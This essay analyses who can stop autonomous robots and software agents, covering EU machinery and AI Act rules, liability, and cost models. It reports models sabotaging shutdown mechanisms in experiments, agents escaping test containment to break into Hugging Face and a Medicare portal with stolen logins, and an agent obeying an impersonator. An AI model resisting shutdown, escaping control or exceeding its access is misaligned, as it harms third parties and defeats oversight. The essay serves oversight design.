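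A driverless car shouldn't wait for an answer in the middle of a junction. After a set time, perhaps 30 seconds, it should move to the side of the road by the safest route it can find, unless it may have hit someone. If it can't move safely, emergency crews need a way to move it without the company's help, such as putting it into neutral and pushing it. San Francisco's officials and Waymo don't want firefighters to spend their time clearing away robotaxis, but pushing the car is better than staying on the line when an ambulance is waiting and nobody picks up the phone.

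If the robot that has pinned the wheelchair is on level ground and no one has answered after a minute, it could also announce that it is about to release its brakes, and then release them. The two passers-by could then roll it away from the woman while someone else keeps trying the number.

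## People affected by software agents

A *software agent* is a program built around an AI model that acts through tools such as a web browser, an email account or a company's computer systems. It has no body, so people cannot take hold of it as the two passers-by can with the robot, and there is nowhere to put a red button. It may run in a data centre in another country while it fills a woman's inbox, orders goods in her name or copies files from her employer's website.

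### What an affected person can block

A person affected by a software agent can usually shut it out of whatever she controls by blocking the sender, changing her password or taking her website offline. But the agent loses access only to her account or site, and may carry on elsewhere.

Perez distinguishes the model from the program that runs it. A model asked to send an email only produces a request, and a program with access to the email account carries it out. People can therefore stop an agent by ordinary means, such as withdrawing its passwords or cutting its connection, whatever the model writes. But several parties control these means, and each can halt only part of the activity.

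| Who acts | What they can halt | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| The affected person | The agent's access to her own accounts and site | Everything it does elsewhere |
| The user who set the task | That task | Orders and messages the agent has already sent |
| The company that runs the agent | Every copy it runs | Copies that others run |
| The cloud provider | Programs on its own computers | Programs on anyone else's computers |

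Strangers probably should not be able to halt a software agent completely. Only people near a delivery robot can press its stop button, but anyone on the internet could press a software agent's, so a prankster could repeatedly halt a hospital's scheduling agent. Agents can also be too obedient. In a case Perez cites, a stranger changed his display name to match the owner's and gave an agent instructions, and it shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges.

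It would be safer to have a narrower stop that lets anyone make an agent leave their own accounts, inbox and devices alone, but lets only the controller halt it everywhere. The program would have to enforce this, because a model may not follow an instruction to stop. In experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, which Perez also reports, some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97 per cent of runs, even when told to allow the shutdown. The tests were artificial, so they don't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

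### Hugging Face, July 2026

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, found an intruder in its systems in July 2026. It closed the way in, replaced the stolen login details and rebuilt the affected machines. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the intrusion. By then the company had informed law enforcement but didn't know which model the agents ran on.

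The agents belonged to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, which had been testing how well its models could attack computer systems. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the break-in to 11–13 July. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether its own data was affected. Neither company knew at that point that OpenAI was the agents' controller.

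OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about one of its tests on 19 July, but at first nobody connected it with Hugging Face. The next day, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face login details among files that the agents had stored on another company's service, and they contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those logins because an intruder had taken them, and its own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI announced the connection on 21 July.

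OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that Hugging Face had detected and stopped the activity before the two companies' security teams connected. But the agents kept running at OpenAI, their controller, and on 19 July some were still breaking into more of OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI began halting the tests after it investigated an alert from that day. It reported that all work with that family of models was shut down by 23 July, but it then found one more version running and shut that down on 29 July.

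OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered a faster response. An alert on 27 June led its staff to the same kind of test, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop it. An outsider who had managed to reach that team in June might well have got the same answer. On 5 July OpenAI took a compromised internal server offline, and two days later it resumed its cyber tests.

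Hugging Face also had specialists and powerful computers. It used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days, after the commercial models it tried first refused to process the attack data. Someone who runs a small online shop would probably struggle to do the same.

### The Medicare portal, June to September 2026

The Australian case involved another internal OpenAI agent, which was researching medical spending. In the early hours of 19 June, Australian time, it broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI says its review found no evidence that the agent had accessed personal information.

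Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament to reconstruct what happened after the breach. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, apparently did not notice it. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, during a review of past tests. On 10 September it wrote to the agency's email address for cybersecurity tip-offs from the public.

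| Stage | Time taken |
|---|---|
| From the breach until OpenAI had recorded it | up to 54 days |
| From then until OpenAI's email | at least 29 days |
| From the email until the agency's staff saw it | about 35½ hours |
| From then until the agency confirmed the weakness | 4 days |

The agency checked that inbox in a "daily sweep", although it also has a cybersecurity centre that works around the clock. A phone call to the centre would probably have been faster. The Prime Minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator learned of the breach nine days after the email. But nearly all of the delay between the breach and when the agency learned of it was on OpenAI's side, and the unread email accounts for less than 2 per cent.

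Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before telling anyone. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* quotes him as concluding that it is "better to inform even with partial information". He also agreed that the breach might never have become known without the email.

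When the affected party can't see the harm, the controller has to make the first contact. Unlike someone pinned by a robot, who knows she needs help, Services Australia had no reason to contact anybody. OpenAI has now told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, and Kwon promised that it would notify those affected immediately in future. A company that sends such a warning should ask for an acknowledgement within a few hours and phone if none arrives.

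### Finding the party behind an agent

People who do notice an agent have a few ways to look for its controller, all of which work best when the operator wants to be found.

The oldest route is the *abuse contact*, an address for complaints about misuse of a network. The organisations that allocate internet addresses in Europe and North America require network operators to register one. A person can look up which network a visit or message came from and write to its contact. The contact usually belongs to a cloud or internet provider, which then has to identify its customer and pass the complaint on. If an agent connects through someone else's service, the complaint goes to that service instead of the agent's operator. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used another customer's account on an outside service as a relay, so a lookup could have led to that service instead of to OpenAI. The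 service could have closed the account, but the agents would have kept running.

Automated visitors to a website normally send a short description of themselves, which can include the operator's name and a contact address. A dishonest or careless operator can put anything there. Digital signatures make false names harder to use. The operator signs each request with a secret key, and the website checks the signature against the operator's published public key. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has a working group on such signatures for automated visitors.

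A signature helps a website recognise only those agents that sign their requests. Human visitors don't sign theirs, so an agent that uses an ordinary browser and doesn't identify itself can pass for a person. A website that refused every unsigned request would block human visitors too.

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan and colleagues, 2024) proposes identifiers for individual instances of AI systems, such as a single chat session. Anyone dealing with an instance could look up information about it. Chan and colleagues think this is most worthwhile for systems that make payments or contact real people. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) describes how an identifier could link an action to the agent's user, its developer and the company that deploys it. That company would attach the identifier to the agent's output and decide who can see it.

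An agent's identifier helps an affected person most by linking the agent to the company that deployed it, because that company can usually halt it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) compares such identifiers to the process numbers that let an operating system restrict one program without affecting the rest. If a thousand copies of an agent are booking restaurants and one keeps ringing the same woman at night, the company could halt that copy alone. The paper also warns that people could steal identifiers or use them to target particular agents and their users. If the agent ringing the woman used a stolen identifier, her complaint would go to an innocent company.

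*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) prefers *decentralised identifiers* because cryptography makes each one unique without a central register or issuer. But a unique identifier doesn't necessarily give people a useful contact. It can show that the same agent was behind two actions, but someone still has to vouch for the company or person responsible. Otherwise an operator could create a new identifier after every complaint. Identity schemes for agents were at an early stage in November 2025, when *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) judged it too soon to tell whether they would work at scale.

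These identifiers might not have helped Hugging Face. OpenAI meant to keep the agents in those tests off the open internet, so it had little reason to give them an identity that outsiders could see. The agents got out through a previously unknown software flaw and, once online, found and used other people's login details. A company can label the traffic it expects to send, but an escaped agent may send traffic the company doesn't know about.

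Matching login details on both sides eventually revealed the source. AI companies could search their records for such matches whenever a victim reports an intrusion. A neutral organisation could receive the victim's evidence, such as scrambled copies of stolen passwords, and ask every large AI company to check for a match. This might have shortened the gap between Hugging Face's discovery and OpenAI's by several days. It would not catch someone who runs a freely available model on their own computers and does not intend to respond.

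### What companies disclose about stopping their agents

Even someone who has identified the company may not be able to find out whether it can halt the agent quickly. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), by Leon Staufer and colleagues, gathered information on 30 widely used agents in six categories, including autonomy and control, and safety. According to Perez, 135 of the index's 240 safety-related entries, or 56 per cent, lacked public information. For 25 of the 30 agents, the developers disclosed no results from internal safety tests. In Perez's summary, most developers disclose almost nothing about oversight or stop features.

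A company may have a good emergency stop that it hasn't described publicly, so these figures measure disclosure, not safety. They still matter to people outside the company, because a customer might find a stop button in the agent's window, but a person receiving the agent's messages never sees that window. A public page for each agent could state who can halt it, how an outsider can request a halt, and how soon a human will answer.

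### The child and the oven

In Perez's kitchen-fire scenario, a child is alone with an overheating oven that an agent controls. She has no account or mechanical stop, and she doesn't understand the system. For a relayed stop, she would have to work out which company runs the agent and persuade someone there to act. The agent may not notice the danger. Perez cites tests by Zhou and colleagues in which the best model recognised the danger in only 13.4 per cent of unsafe situations set for an assistant that acts in the physical world. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

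When a software agent controls an oven, its lack of a body is less of an obstacle to an emergency stop, because it can only hurt people through the oven. A button that cuts power to the heating elements would work no matter who runs the agent or where. The button needs its own circuit so that the agent can't override it. It should also latch, staying pressed until someone releases it, because the agent could otherwise treat the halt as a fault and switch the oven back on. After the button is released, the oven should ignore remote commands until a person standing at it turns remote control back on.

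The first protection should be a thermal cut-out that software can't change, because it would act even if the child were asleep. Cutting the power with the button doesn't put out a fire, so if there are already flames, she should leave and ring the fire brigade instead of reaching across the hob. The button is most useful earlier, when she smells burning and the oven won't respond to its touchscreen. It would need to be somewhere she could reach without leaning over anything hot.

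This reasoning supports a physical control on every device that software can operate and that could injure someone. Many devices already have a suitable switch or a plug within reach, so the extra cost would often be small. Stopping an oven by mistake usually does no more than delay a meal. But the control should not always cut the power, because a ventilator has to keep a patient breathing and an electric door lock must still open from the inside. On such devices, it should block the software's commands and leave the device in its safe state, with manual operation if possible. The EU's AI Act requires a way to stop high-risk AI systems, but it gives that control to the people assigned to oversee them, which wouldn't help a bystander such as a child in a kitchen.

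A button on the oven doesn't stop the agent from operating the heater in the next room. Unplugging the home's router would cut off an agent that runs in a data centre, but the oven might stay at the last temperature it received. The robotic bins in New York similarly kept carrying out their last command before the team added a watchdog. A home with many connected devices could therefore have one switch by the door that makes them all ignore commands from software and return to a safe setting. The child would still need to know about the switch, so her parents should show it to her and let her try it.

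## Who may stop a machine, and what the law requires of its maker

The law treats three questions separately: whether an oven must have a stop button, whether a child may press it, and who pays if she presses it without good reason. A stop button doesn't by itself give strangers the right to press it, and strangers may have the right to stop a machine that has no button.

### The EU's rule on emergency stops

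From 20 January 2027, the Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), governs whether most machines sold in the EU must have an emergency stop. Until then, makers follow a 2006 directive, which also requires an emergency stop on most machinery, with two exceptions, according to the European Commission.

The new regulation requires a machine to have at least one emergency stop device, so that people can avert a present or imminent danger. Hand-held and hand-guided machines are exempt, as they are under ISO 13850. Machines are also exempt if the device would not reduce the risk, because it would neither shorten the stopping time nor allow the special measures the danger requires. The stop must back up other safeguards and may not replace them.

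The emergency-stop control must be clearly visible and quickly accessible, but the regulation doesn't specify for whom. It defines operators as the people who install, run, adjust, maintain, clean, repair or move a machine. An *exposed person* is anyone wholly or partly in a danger zone, which would include a passer-by next to a robot. The emergency-stop rule mentions neither group, so the text allows a maker to argue that a button within the operator's reach is enough. That seems a poor reading of a rule about averting danger, since anyone may be the person in danger.

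Elsewhere the regulation does give exposed persons some power over a machine. If the operator can't check that the danger zone is clear, and the machine can't prevent itself from starting while someone is there, it must give a warning before starting. People in the zone must then have time to leave or prevent the start. On mobile machines, however, this rule applies only to reversing.

The regulation also leaves out many machines that endanger bystanders. It excludes aircraft, most electrical household appliances, and cars and tractors that come under the EU's vehicle rules. It therefore covers a factory robot and probably a delivery robot, but not a robotaxi, a drone or the child's oven.

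### Machines that travel

The requirement is weaker than it looks even for a delivery robot, because the regulation's whole section on stopping, including the emergency stop, does not apply to a mobile machine's "travelling function". The robot's motorised lid might need an emergency stop, but the wheels that press the woman's wheelchair against the lamp post would not.

The EU's machinery law has different rules for travelling. An autonomous mobile machine must work in an enclosed zone with guards or protective devices, or carry devices that detect people, animals and obstacles nearby, or both if the risk assessment calls for it. A pavement robot can't work in an enclosed zone, so it has to rely on detection. The maker's general duty to minimise risks could lead it to fit a stop button as well, but the law doesn't expressly require one, whereas Japan's traffic law does.

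Autonomous mobile machines must also have a *supervisory function* "where relevant". It lets a supervisor, who need not watch constantly, remotely receive information from the machine and stop it, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state. The machine must alert the supervisor to dangerous situations that need intervention, and it must not be able to operate while the function is inactive.

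The maker therefore has to give the controller a means of stopping the machine when someone calls for it. These provisions don't require a way for that person to reach the controller, such as a telephone number or an intercom. If the robot mistakes the wheelchair for an ordinary obstacle, the supervisor may get no alert, and the passers-by have no guaranteed way to alert her themselves.

One condition could prevent a supervisor from stopping the machine. The machine may accept her commands only when she can see its movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and its protective devices are working. This makes sense for commands to start or move, but read literally, it also covers commands to stop. If a caller told her that the machine was crushing somebody, she could not halt it if mud covered the camera. A machine that halted by itself whenever its cameras or sensors failed would avoid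 the problem. Lawmakers could also exempt the stop command from the condition.

The regulation already has a two-part rule about people getting shut inside machines, much like the one proposed for bystanders. The maker must prevent this or, where it can't, provide "a means of summoning help". The rule doesn't cover someone caught against the outside of a small machine. Adding a few words would extend it to anyone trapped by a machine in any way.

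A member state might struggle to make that change alone, because it cannot keep compliant machines off the market for reasons that the regulation already covers. It can make rules to protect people while machines are in use, and the travelling rules apply "without prejudice to road traffic regulations". A national traffic law like Japan's therefore looks more promising than a national product law. Courts might still have to decide whether it could require a button that the EU's machinery rules do not.

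### The overseer's button in the AI Act

Under Article 14(4)(e) of the EU's AI Act, as Perez quotes it, the overseer of a high-risk AI system must be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The Act does not give the person in danger the same power. The company that supplies the system must build the stop, and the organisation that uses the system must make sure somebody oversees it. According to Perez, neither duty determines who may order a halt or on what evidence.

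The article was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law, postponed it. It now applies from 2 December 2027 to systems that the Act lists by their use, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. The amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force* by the transport organisation ERTICO.

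A maker that lawfully sells one unit of a system before the relevant date can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

The amending law also means that the article no longer applies directly to machinery. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, an explainer from a French occupational risk body, notes that a manufacturer should not in principle need a separate assessment under the AI Act. Instead, the European Commission must add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. They will cover only high-risk AI. Whether software counts as a safety component depends on the purpose its supplier gives it, and software that only automates a task or makes it more convenient does not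 count.

The provisions that the Commission must match include the overseer's stop but not Article 26, which requires an organisation using a high-risk system to suspend it when the organisation has "reason to consider" that the system presents a risk. This duty could have helped bystanders a good deal, because a call from one of them might give the operator such a reason, and keeping the robot running would then break the law. The omission is understandable, because the Machinery Regulation mainly governs makers and Article 26 governs users, but it leaves the duty to suspend a dangerous robot to other laws.

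### Who may use the stop

The law puts tighter limits on who may stop a machine where a mistaken stop could do more harm. The table compares five settings, mostly from Perez.

| Setting | Who may order the stop | What other people can do |
|---|---|---|
| London Underground escalator | Anyone, in an emergency | They need no one else's permission |
| American process plant | Qualified operators | Workers can refuse dangerous work |
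| Californian oil refinery | The qualified operator in charge | Any employee can recommend a shutdown |
| British train between stations | The driver | Passengers can alert the driver |
| Autonomous mobile machine in the EU | The remote supervisor | The supervisory rule gives them no role |

The worker who first notices a leak in an American process plant may not be a qualified operator. Federal law gives her a right to refuse work that she reasonably believes would cause death or serious injury. The Supreme Court upheld this right in *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980), where two maintenance workers had refused to walk on a wire screen above a factory floor soon after a colleague fell through it and died.

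The right to refuse lets a worker stay away from the danger without losing her job, but it doesn't stop the machine for anyone else. It would also add little for pedestrians, who can already walk away from a robot if they are free to move. The woman in the pinned wheelchair can't leave, so she needs somebody to halt the robot.

California went further after a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery. Since October 2017, refinery employers have had to guarantee every employee the authority to recommend a partial or complete shutdown "based on a process safety hazard". The qualified operator in charge of the unit has the authority to order one. A worker who smells gas can therefore recommend a shutdown to someone who knows how to shut the unit down safely. But the operator can refuse, and a recommendation is of little use if a manager has made it clear that shutdowns are unwelcome.

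Under the Metropolitan Railway's rule book of 1898, engine drivers, guards, gatekeepers and others likely to be near an obstruction had to carry detonators, small explosive charges that they clipped to the rail. A driver whose train set one off had to stop. If no further signal followed, he had to treat its absence as a danger signal too. The rule let many people stop a train, but all of them were railway staff who had learned where to put the charges.

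An Act of 1868 instead required a way for passengers to contact the train's crew, and the modern British rule requires a way to reach "a person who is in a position to take appropriate action". That wording would suit a law on relayed stops, because a company could not satisfy it with a postal address or a call centre whose staff have no power to halt the machine.

Public authorities can also stop machines, which protects people from later accidents but rarely happens in time for the first victim. An American workplace inspector who finds an imminent danger can't close the plant, and the Secretary of Labor has to ask a federal court for an order. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, 22 days after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian.

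### Who answers for a needless stop

Transport for London's byelaws contain two tests for someone who presses a button. Nobody may stop an escalator except "in an emergency", and nobody may activate an emergency system "without reasonable cause". The tests can give different results when a person makes an honest mistake. If she sees a scarf disappear under a step and presses the button, but the scarf turns out to be loose, she had reasonable cause although there was no emergency. A law on robots should use the second test, because a bystander can only act on what she sees.

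The evidence she needs should also depend on what a needless stop would cost. Suppose that stopping prevents harm *H* if the danger is real and causes harm *h* if it isn't, and that she puts the probability of real danger at *p*. Pressing does more good than harm on average if *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*h*, which means that

*p* > *h*/(*H* + *h*)

If failing to stop a real danger does 100 units of harm (*H*) and needlessly stopping a delivery robot does 1 (*h*), both invented figures, a person should press the button whenever she thinks the chance of real danger is above about 1 per cent. For a crowded escalator, where *h* might be 25, the threshold is 20 per cent. A court that required danger to be more likely than not would be too strict in both cases.

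Fines seem fair for pranks. British law reserves more serious criminal charges for people whose interference endangers others on the railway. But punishing pranksters does not relieve the maker of responsibility. The European Union requires makers to design for reasonably foreseeable misuse, which includes misuse that "may result from readily predictable human behaviour". A child pressing a big red button is easy to predict, so if a robot tips over when it stops, its maker should not be able to blame the child.

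Someone injured by a needless stop may have nobody to sue. In *Holzhauer v. Saks* (1997), the injured man relied on the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur*. It allows a court to infer negligence from an accident that would not normally happen without negligence, usually only if the defendant had exclusive control of whatever caused the harm. An escalator with a stop button that any customer can press doesn't meet that condition, so Maryland's highest court refused to make the inference. A court in Washington state reached a similar result in another escalator case the same year.

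The injured person then has to prove what went wrong, although the store has the machine and its maintenance records. The button also helps the store even if nobody pressed it, because someone who has just fallen may not be able to tell whether a stranger stopped the machine or a mechanical fault did.

A log would remove much of this uncertainty. If the machine records whether the button, a sensor, the software or a remote command caused each halt, a court can at least tell a press from a fault. The log wouldn't show who pressed the button, but a court usually wouldn't need to know that. The EU already requires makers of machines whose behaviour can change as they learn to enable a record of safety-related decisions by software-based safety systems. The data must be kept for one year, but "exclusively" to demonstrate compliance when a national authority asks, so the rule gives an injured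 pedestrian no right to see it.

### Who answers when nobody stops the machine

In most American states, a passer-by has no general duty to rescue a stranger, so the people who walked past Steven McCluskey at Davis station probably broke no law. Germany punishes people who fail to help in an accident when they reasonably could have. A similar duty to press stop buttons would be risky while few people know what the buttons on unfamiliar machines do.

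Staff are in a different position because stopping the machine is part of their job. But a company can assign someone to watch a system without giving her the time, information or controls to stop it. Perez reports that legal scholars call such a person a "liability sponge" because she absorbs the blame without real control. He also cites Ben Green's study of 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms, which concluded that people can't perform the checks those policies rely on. Someone who supervises 50 robots and gets no alert when one pins a wheelchair should not take the blame for the company that set up her job.

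Responsibility should fall on those whose decisions made a prompt stop impossible. The maker should be responsible for an emergency stop that fails or that nobody can reach, and the operator for an unstaffed telephone line. An individual controller should be responsible mainly for ignoring a clear request that she had the means to carry out.

### What laws on AI require

Few laws written specifically for AI deal with stopping a system. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding stopping requirements in only seven. None fully specifies how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve afterwards or when the system may run again.

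Seven out of forty is 17.5 per cent, but this isn't the share of AI systems that the law requires to have a stop. The survey includes private frameworks, which bind at most the companies that adopt them, and a robot can also need an emergency stop under a machinery law unrelated to AI. The figure is more informative about software agents, which machinery law doesn't cover.

Counting the legal requirements for a stop also doesn't show who may use it. Under the AI Act, the overseer may. Korea's emergency shutdown of intelligent information services applies only when a government agency requests it. According to Perez, no American law or order specific to AI gives anyone the power to halt a system in operation. The Council of Europe's AI convention says people should be able to contest what AI systems do, but sets up no procedure for doing so. None of these lets an affected person stop a system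 herself, though Chinese or Vietnamese law could differ.

Without a dedicated law for halting AI systems, governments improvise with other laws. On 12 June 2026 the US government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two models made by the AI company Anthropic. The company couldn't separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, including many people the order didn't cover. It finished restoring access on 1 July.

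### Should people in danger have a right to stop the machine?

The main reason for a right to stop a machine is that the person in danger often knows about the danger first. She has not agreed to the risk, and she usually gains nothing from the machine. Perez points out that the company gains from keeping it running, so it has a weaker incentive to stop it. Remote staff also become less vigilant when the machine they monitor rarely needs them.

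A right to stop a machine would also remove some hesitation. After Carolyn Marvin's citation for blocking a delivery robot in Philadelphia, a passer-by could reasonably wonder whether touching one would get her into trouble. A law could protect anyone who stops a machine in good faith from penalties and from claims for the delay. That protection would be easy to grant, but it would help little unless the maker also had to fit a control that she can find.

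The argument for letting only trained staff stop a machine is that some machines are dangerous to stop. On 5 July 2013, an engineer parked an oil train on a slope above Lac-Mégantic in Quebec, with too few hand brakes applied to hold it without the air brakes. A fire later broke out in the leading locomotive. The firefighters shut off its fuel and electrical breakers, as the railway's instructions directed, which left no engine running to supply the air brakes. The pressure leaked away, the train rolled into the town, and 47 people died in the fire and explosions.

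The firefighters had good reason to shut the engine down, and a passer-by with a stop button would have known even less about the brakes. But the firefighters were trained and were following the railway's instructions, so the accident also shows the risk of relying on expertise. Enough hand brakes would have held the train no matter who shut off the engine. Where a maker can build in that kind of protection, there is less reason to keep strangers from using the stop.

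Impersonation is a better argument for restricting who may stop a system, at least for software. One agent shut itself down at the request of a stranger using someone else's display name. The right to stop a physical machine therefore shouldn't automatically extend to halting a program over the internet.

Companies might also use a public right to stop machines as an excuse to employ fewer supervisors. Lawmakers could prevent this by keeping the operator's duties unchanged, just as EU law treats the emergency stop as a backup.

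The two positions conflict less if the law separates machines by whether an immediate halt can be made safe. Where the maker can make it safe, it should have to fit a stop that anyone may use with reasonable cause. For other machines, a person in danger should have a right to reach someone able to act. Whoever receives the request would have to bring the machine to a safe state or record a reason for refusing, which would go further than California's right to recommend a shutdown. If the refusal turned out to be wrong, the injured person would have evidence of which company received her request, when it arrived and why nobody acted on it.

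## Choosing between the two approaches in different settings

If the law requires an open-access stop on every machine that its maker can make safe to halt immediately, someone still has to decide which machines qualify. Two tests can help. The time test compares the time each approach takes with the time the person in danger has. The net-effect test weighs the harm that justified stops prevent against the harm and cost of false stops.

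### The time test

Both totals measure the time from when the danger first appears until the machine has stopped. The times below are assumptions for a pavement robot with a legible notice and a well-run control room.

| Step | Open-access stop | Relayed stop |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the danger | 1.5 s | 1.5 s |
| Reach the button, or find the number and dial it | 1 s | 11.5 s |
| Press the button, or get connected | 0.5 s | 15 s |
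| Identify the robot and explain the danger | – | 25 s |
| The controller decides | – | 5 s |
| The command reaches the robot | – | 1 s |
| The robot stops | 1 s | 1 s |
| **Total** | **4 s** | **60 s** |

Suppose the robot that has pinned the wheelchair will tip it over after 20 seconds. The button stops the robot in 4 seconds, while stopping it by telephone takes 60. If the controller halted the robot before asking for an explanation, that would fall to 35 seconds, or to about 20 with an intercom, which leaves no margin.

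The test has to start with whether a halt would end the danger. Suppose a robot is blocking a kerb ramp, as in Emily Ackerman's case, and a wheelchair user in the road has 20 seconds before the lights change. Someone could press the stop button in three seconds, but that wouldn't help because the robot is already standing still. The controller could move it, but by then traffic would have been flowing for 40 seconds. Neither approach is good enough here, so the company has to keep its robots from waiting on ramps, or let people release the brakes and roll them aside. If the wheelchair user is still on the pavement and can't cross, a minute's wait is a nuisance rather than a danger, and calling the controller is enough.

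In a real emergency, people rarely know how much time they have to prevent an injury. In a simple model, an injury that hasn't happened yet is equally likely to happen in any given second, and takes *m* seconds on average. A stop that takes *T* seconds is then in time in a fraction *e*^(−*T*/*m*) of cases. If *m* is 30 seconds, the 4-second button is in time in 88 per cent of cases and the 60-second stop in 14 per cent. If *m* is ten minutes, the figures are 99 and 90 per cent, so the button's advantage shrinks to 9 percentage points.

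### The net-effect test

A control that strangers can use will also attract false stops. Its net effect over a year is

*N* = *E·u·s·H* − *F·h*

where *E* is the number of real emergencies, *u* the share in which somebody uses the control, *s* the share of those attempts that succeed in time, and *H* the average harm that a successful stop averts. *F* is the number of false stops and *h* the average harm and cost of each.

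The invented fleet of 1,000 robots described earlier had five pranks a day and one emergency every twenty days, or 1,825 false stops and about 18 emergencies a year. Suppose someone uses the control in half of the emergencies and a successful stop prevents £20,000 of harm. For the button, *s* comes from the time test. For the relayed stop, *s* is the time test's share multiplied by 77 per cent, the chance calculated earlier that every step of the call works.

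Suppose also that pranksters would call the controller as often as they would press the stop button, and that controllers recognise every prank call, at a cost of £5 each in staff time. A false press costs £5 if it only delays a parcel. If one false press in 200 also causes a £20,000 injury, the average cost of a false press rises to £105.

| How fast the danger develops | Cost of a false press | Net effect of the button | Net effect of the relayed stop |
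|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds on average | £5 | £148,000 | £10,000 |
| 30 seconds on average | £105 | −£34,000 | £10,000 |
| 10 minutes on average | £5 | £170,000 | £116,000 |
| 10 minutes on average | £105 | −£13,000 | £116,000 |

In every row, the better approach depends mainly on the cost of a false press. The button does better than the relayed stop until a false press costs about £81 on average when danger develops quickly, or about £34 when it develops slowly. The other inputs matter less. With false presses at £5, pranks would have to become 17 times as common, or people would have to ignore the button in 97 per cent of emergencies, for the button in the first row to roughly break even.

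All these amounts are invented, and putting a price on an injury is contentious. But *h* varies enormously between machines, from a late parcel to a drone falling on someone, so designers should try to measure it first.

The test should count everyone's losses, because the operator pays for late parcels while strangers suffer most of the injuries. An operator that looked only at its own accounts would count the £9,000 a year that false stops cost it, but would not count the injuries unless it had to pay compensation.

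### Seven settings compared

The ratings in this table are judgements based on how each kind of machine moves and who is usually near it.

| Setting | Time until serious harm | Harm from a false stop | Arrangement that fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory and warehouse vehicles | Seconds | Low if the load is secure | Buttons on the vehicle |
| Mines | Seconds | Usually low | Stops that people can use from a distance |
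| Farm machines | Seconds | Low in most fields | Reliable detection, buttons at ground level and a number at the gate |
| Pavement robots | Seconds when pushing, longer when blocking | Low on level ground | A button that also calls the controller |
| Robotaxis | Seconds | Low when parked, high at speed | An outside button at low speed and a line to the controller |
| Home and humanoid robots | Seconds | Low on wheels, higher on legs | A button on the body that leads to a safe state |
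| Drones | Seconds in contact, longer overhead | Low in contact, high overhead | A button for entanglement and a line to the pilot |

The choice between a local stop and a route to a responsible controller depends mainly on whether anyone can safely reach a button and on what happens when the machine halts. If speed were the only concern, a local stop would be the better choice in almost every setting.

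### Factories and mines

Factory and warehouse vehicles are the easiest case because they move slowly on flat floors, and site staff can tell everyone who enters what the red button does. ISO's *Industrial trucks* (2023), or ISO 3691-4, is the safety standard for driverless trucks, including the autonomous mobile robots that carry goods around warehouses. The previous edition (ISO, 2020) covered the emergency stop and the detection of people in the truck's path in separate clauses. According to TÜV Rheinland (2021), a testing company, the standard also lists the performance level that each protective measure needs.

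That protection was designed for people who know the site. ISO (2020) set no requirements for the hazards of trucks "intended to operate in areas open to persons unaware of the hazards". A night cleaner who has been shown the button benefits from it as much as the truck's operator does. A customer in a DIY shop where the same truck restocks the shelves is in the same position as a pedestrian beside a delivery robot, and the shop can't rely on this standard to protect him. The maker should also test the stop with the tallest permitted load, because hard braking can throw boxes off the front.

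A mining haul truck can weigh several hundred tonnes, so nobody should approach one to press a stop button. ISO's *Earth-moving machinery and mining* (2017), the first edition of ISO 17757, therefore requires that every autonomous machine can be stopped "from a safe, remote distance". A remote supervisor who runs the machines must have an *all-stop*, which halts everything under their control. If the risk assessment shows a need, the mine must also have a separate *remote stop*, which lets "a person" halt every machine within a set range of a portable device.

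That wording would allow a mine to give the device to contractors and visitors as well as operators, but does not require it to. ISO replaced the edition in 2019. A contents list from Germany's standards body, DIN, apparently for the new edition, still has headings for both systems.

The standard also recommends that suppliers state the expected and maximum delays before the brakes act. Makers of pavement robots could publish the same two figures, and anyone could then run the time test on their machines.

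Some underground mines put the stop at the entrance to the area instead of on the machine. Holmes Safety Association's training presentation *Autonomous vehicles Surface and underground* (2023) describes pairs of barriers, one for people and one for equipment, at every entrance to a zone where driverless loaders work. In an emergency, people are expected to break the barrier's electronic connection, which shuts the loader down so that they can walk through. Pressing the emergency stop on the barrier's control panel also shuts it down. This is close to an open-access stop, and people can use it without approaching the loader. It works because a tunnel, unlike a pavement, has few entrances.

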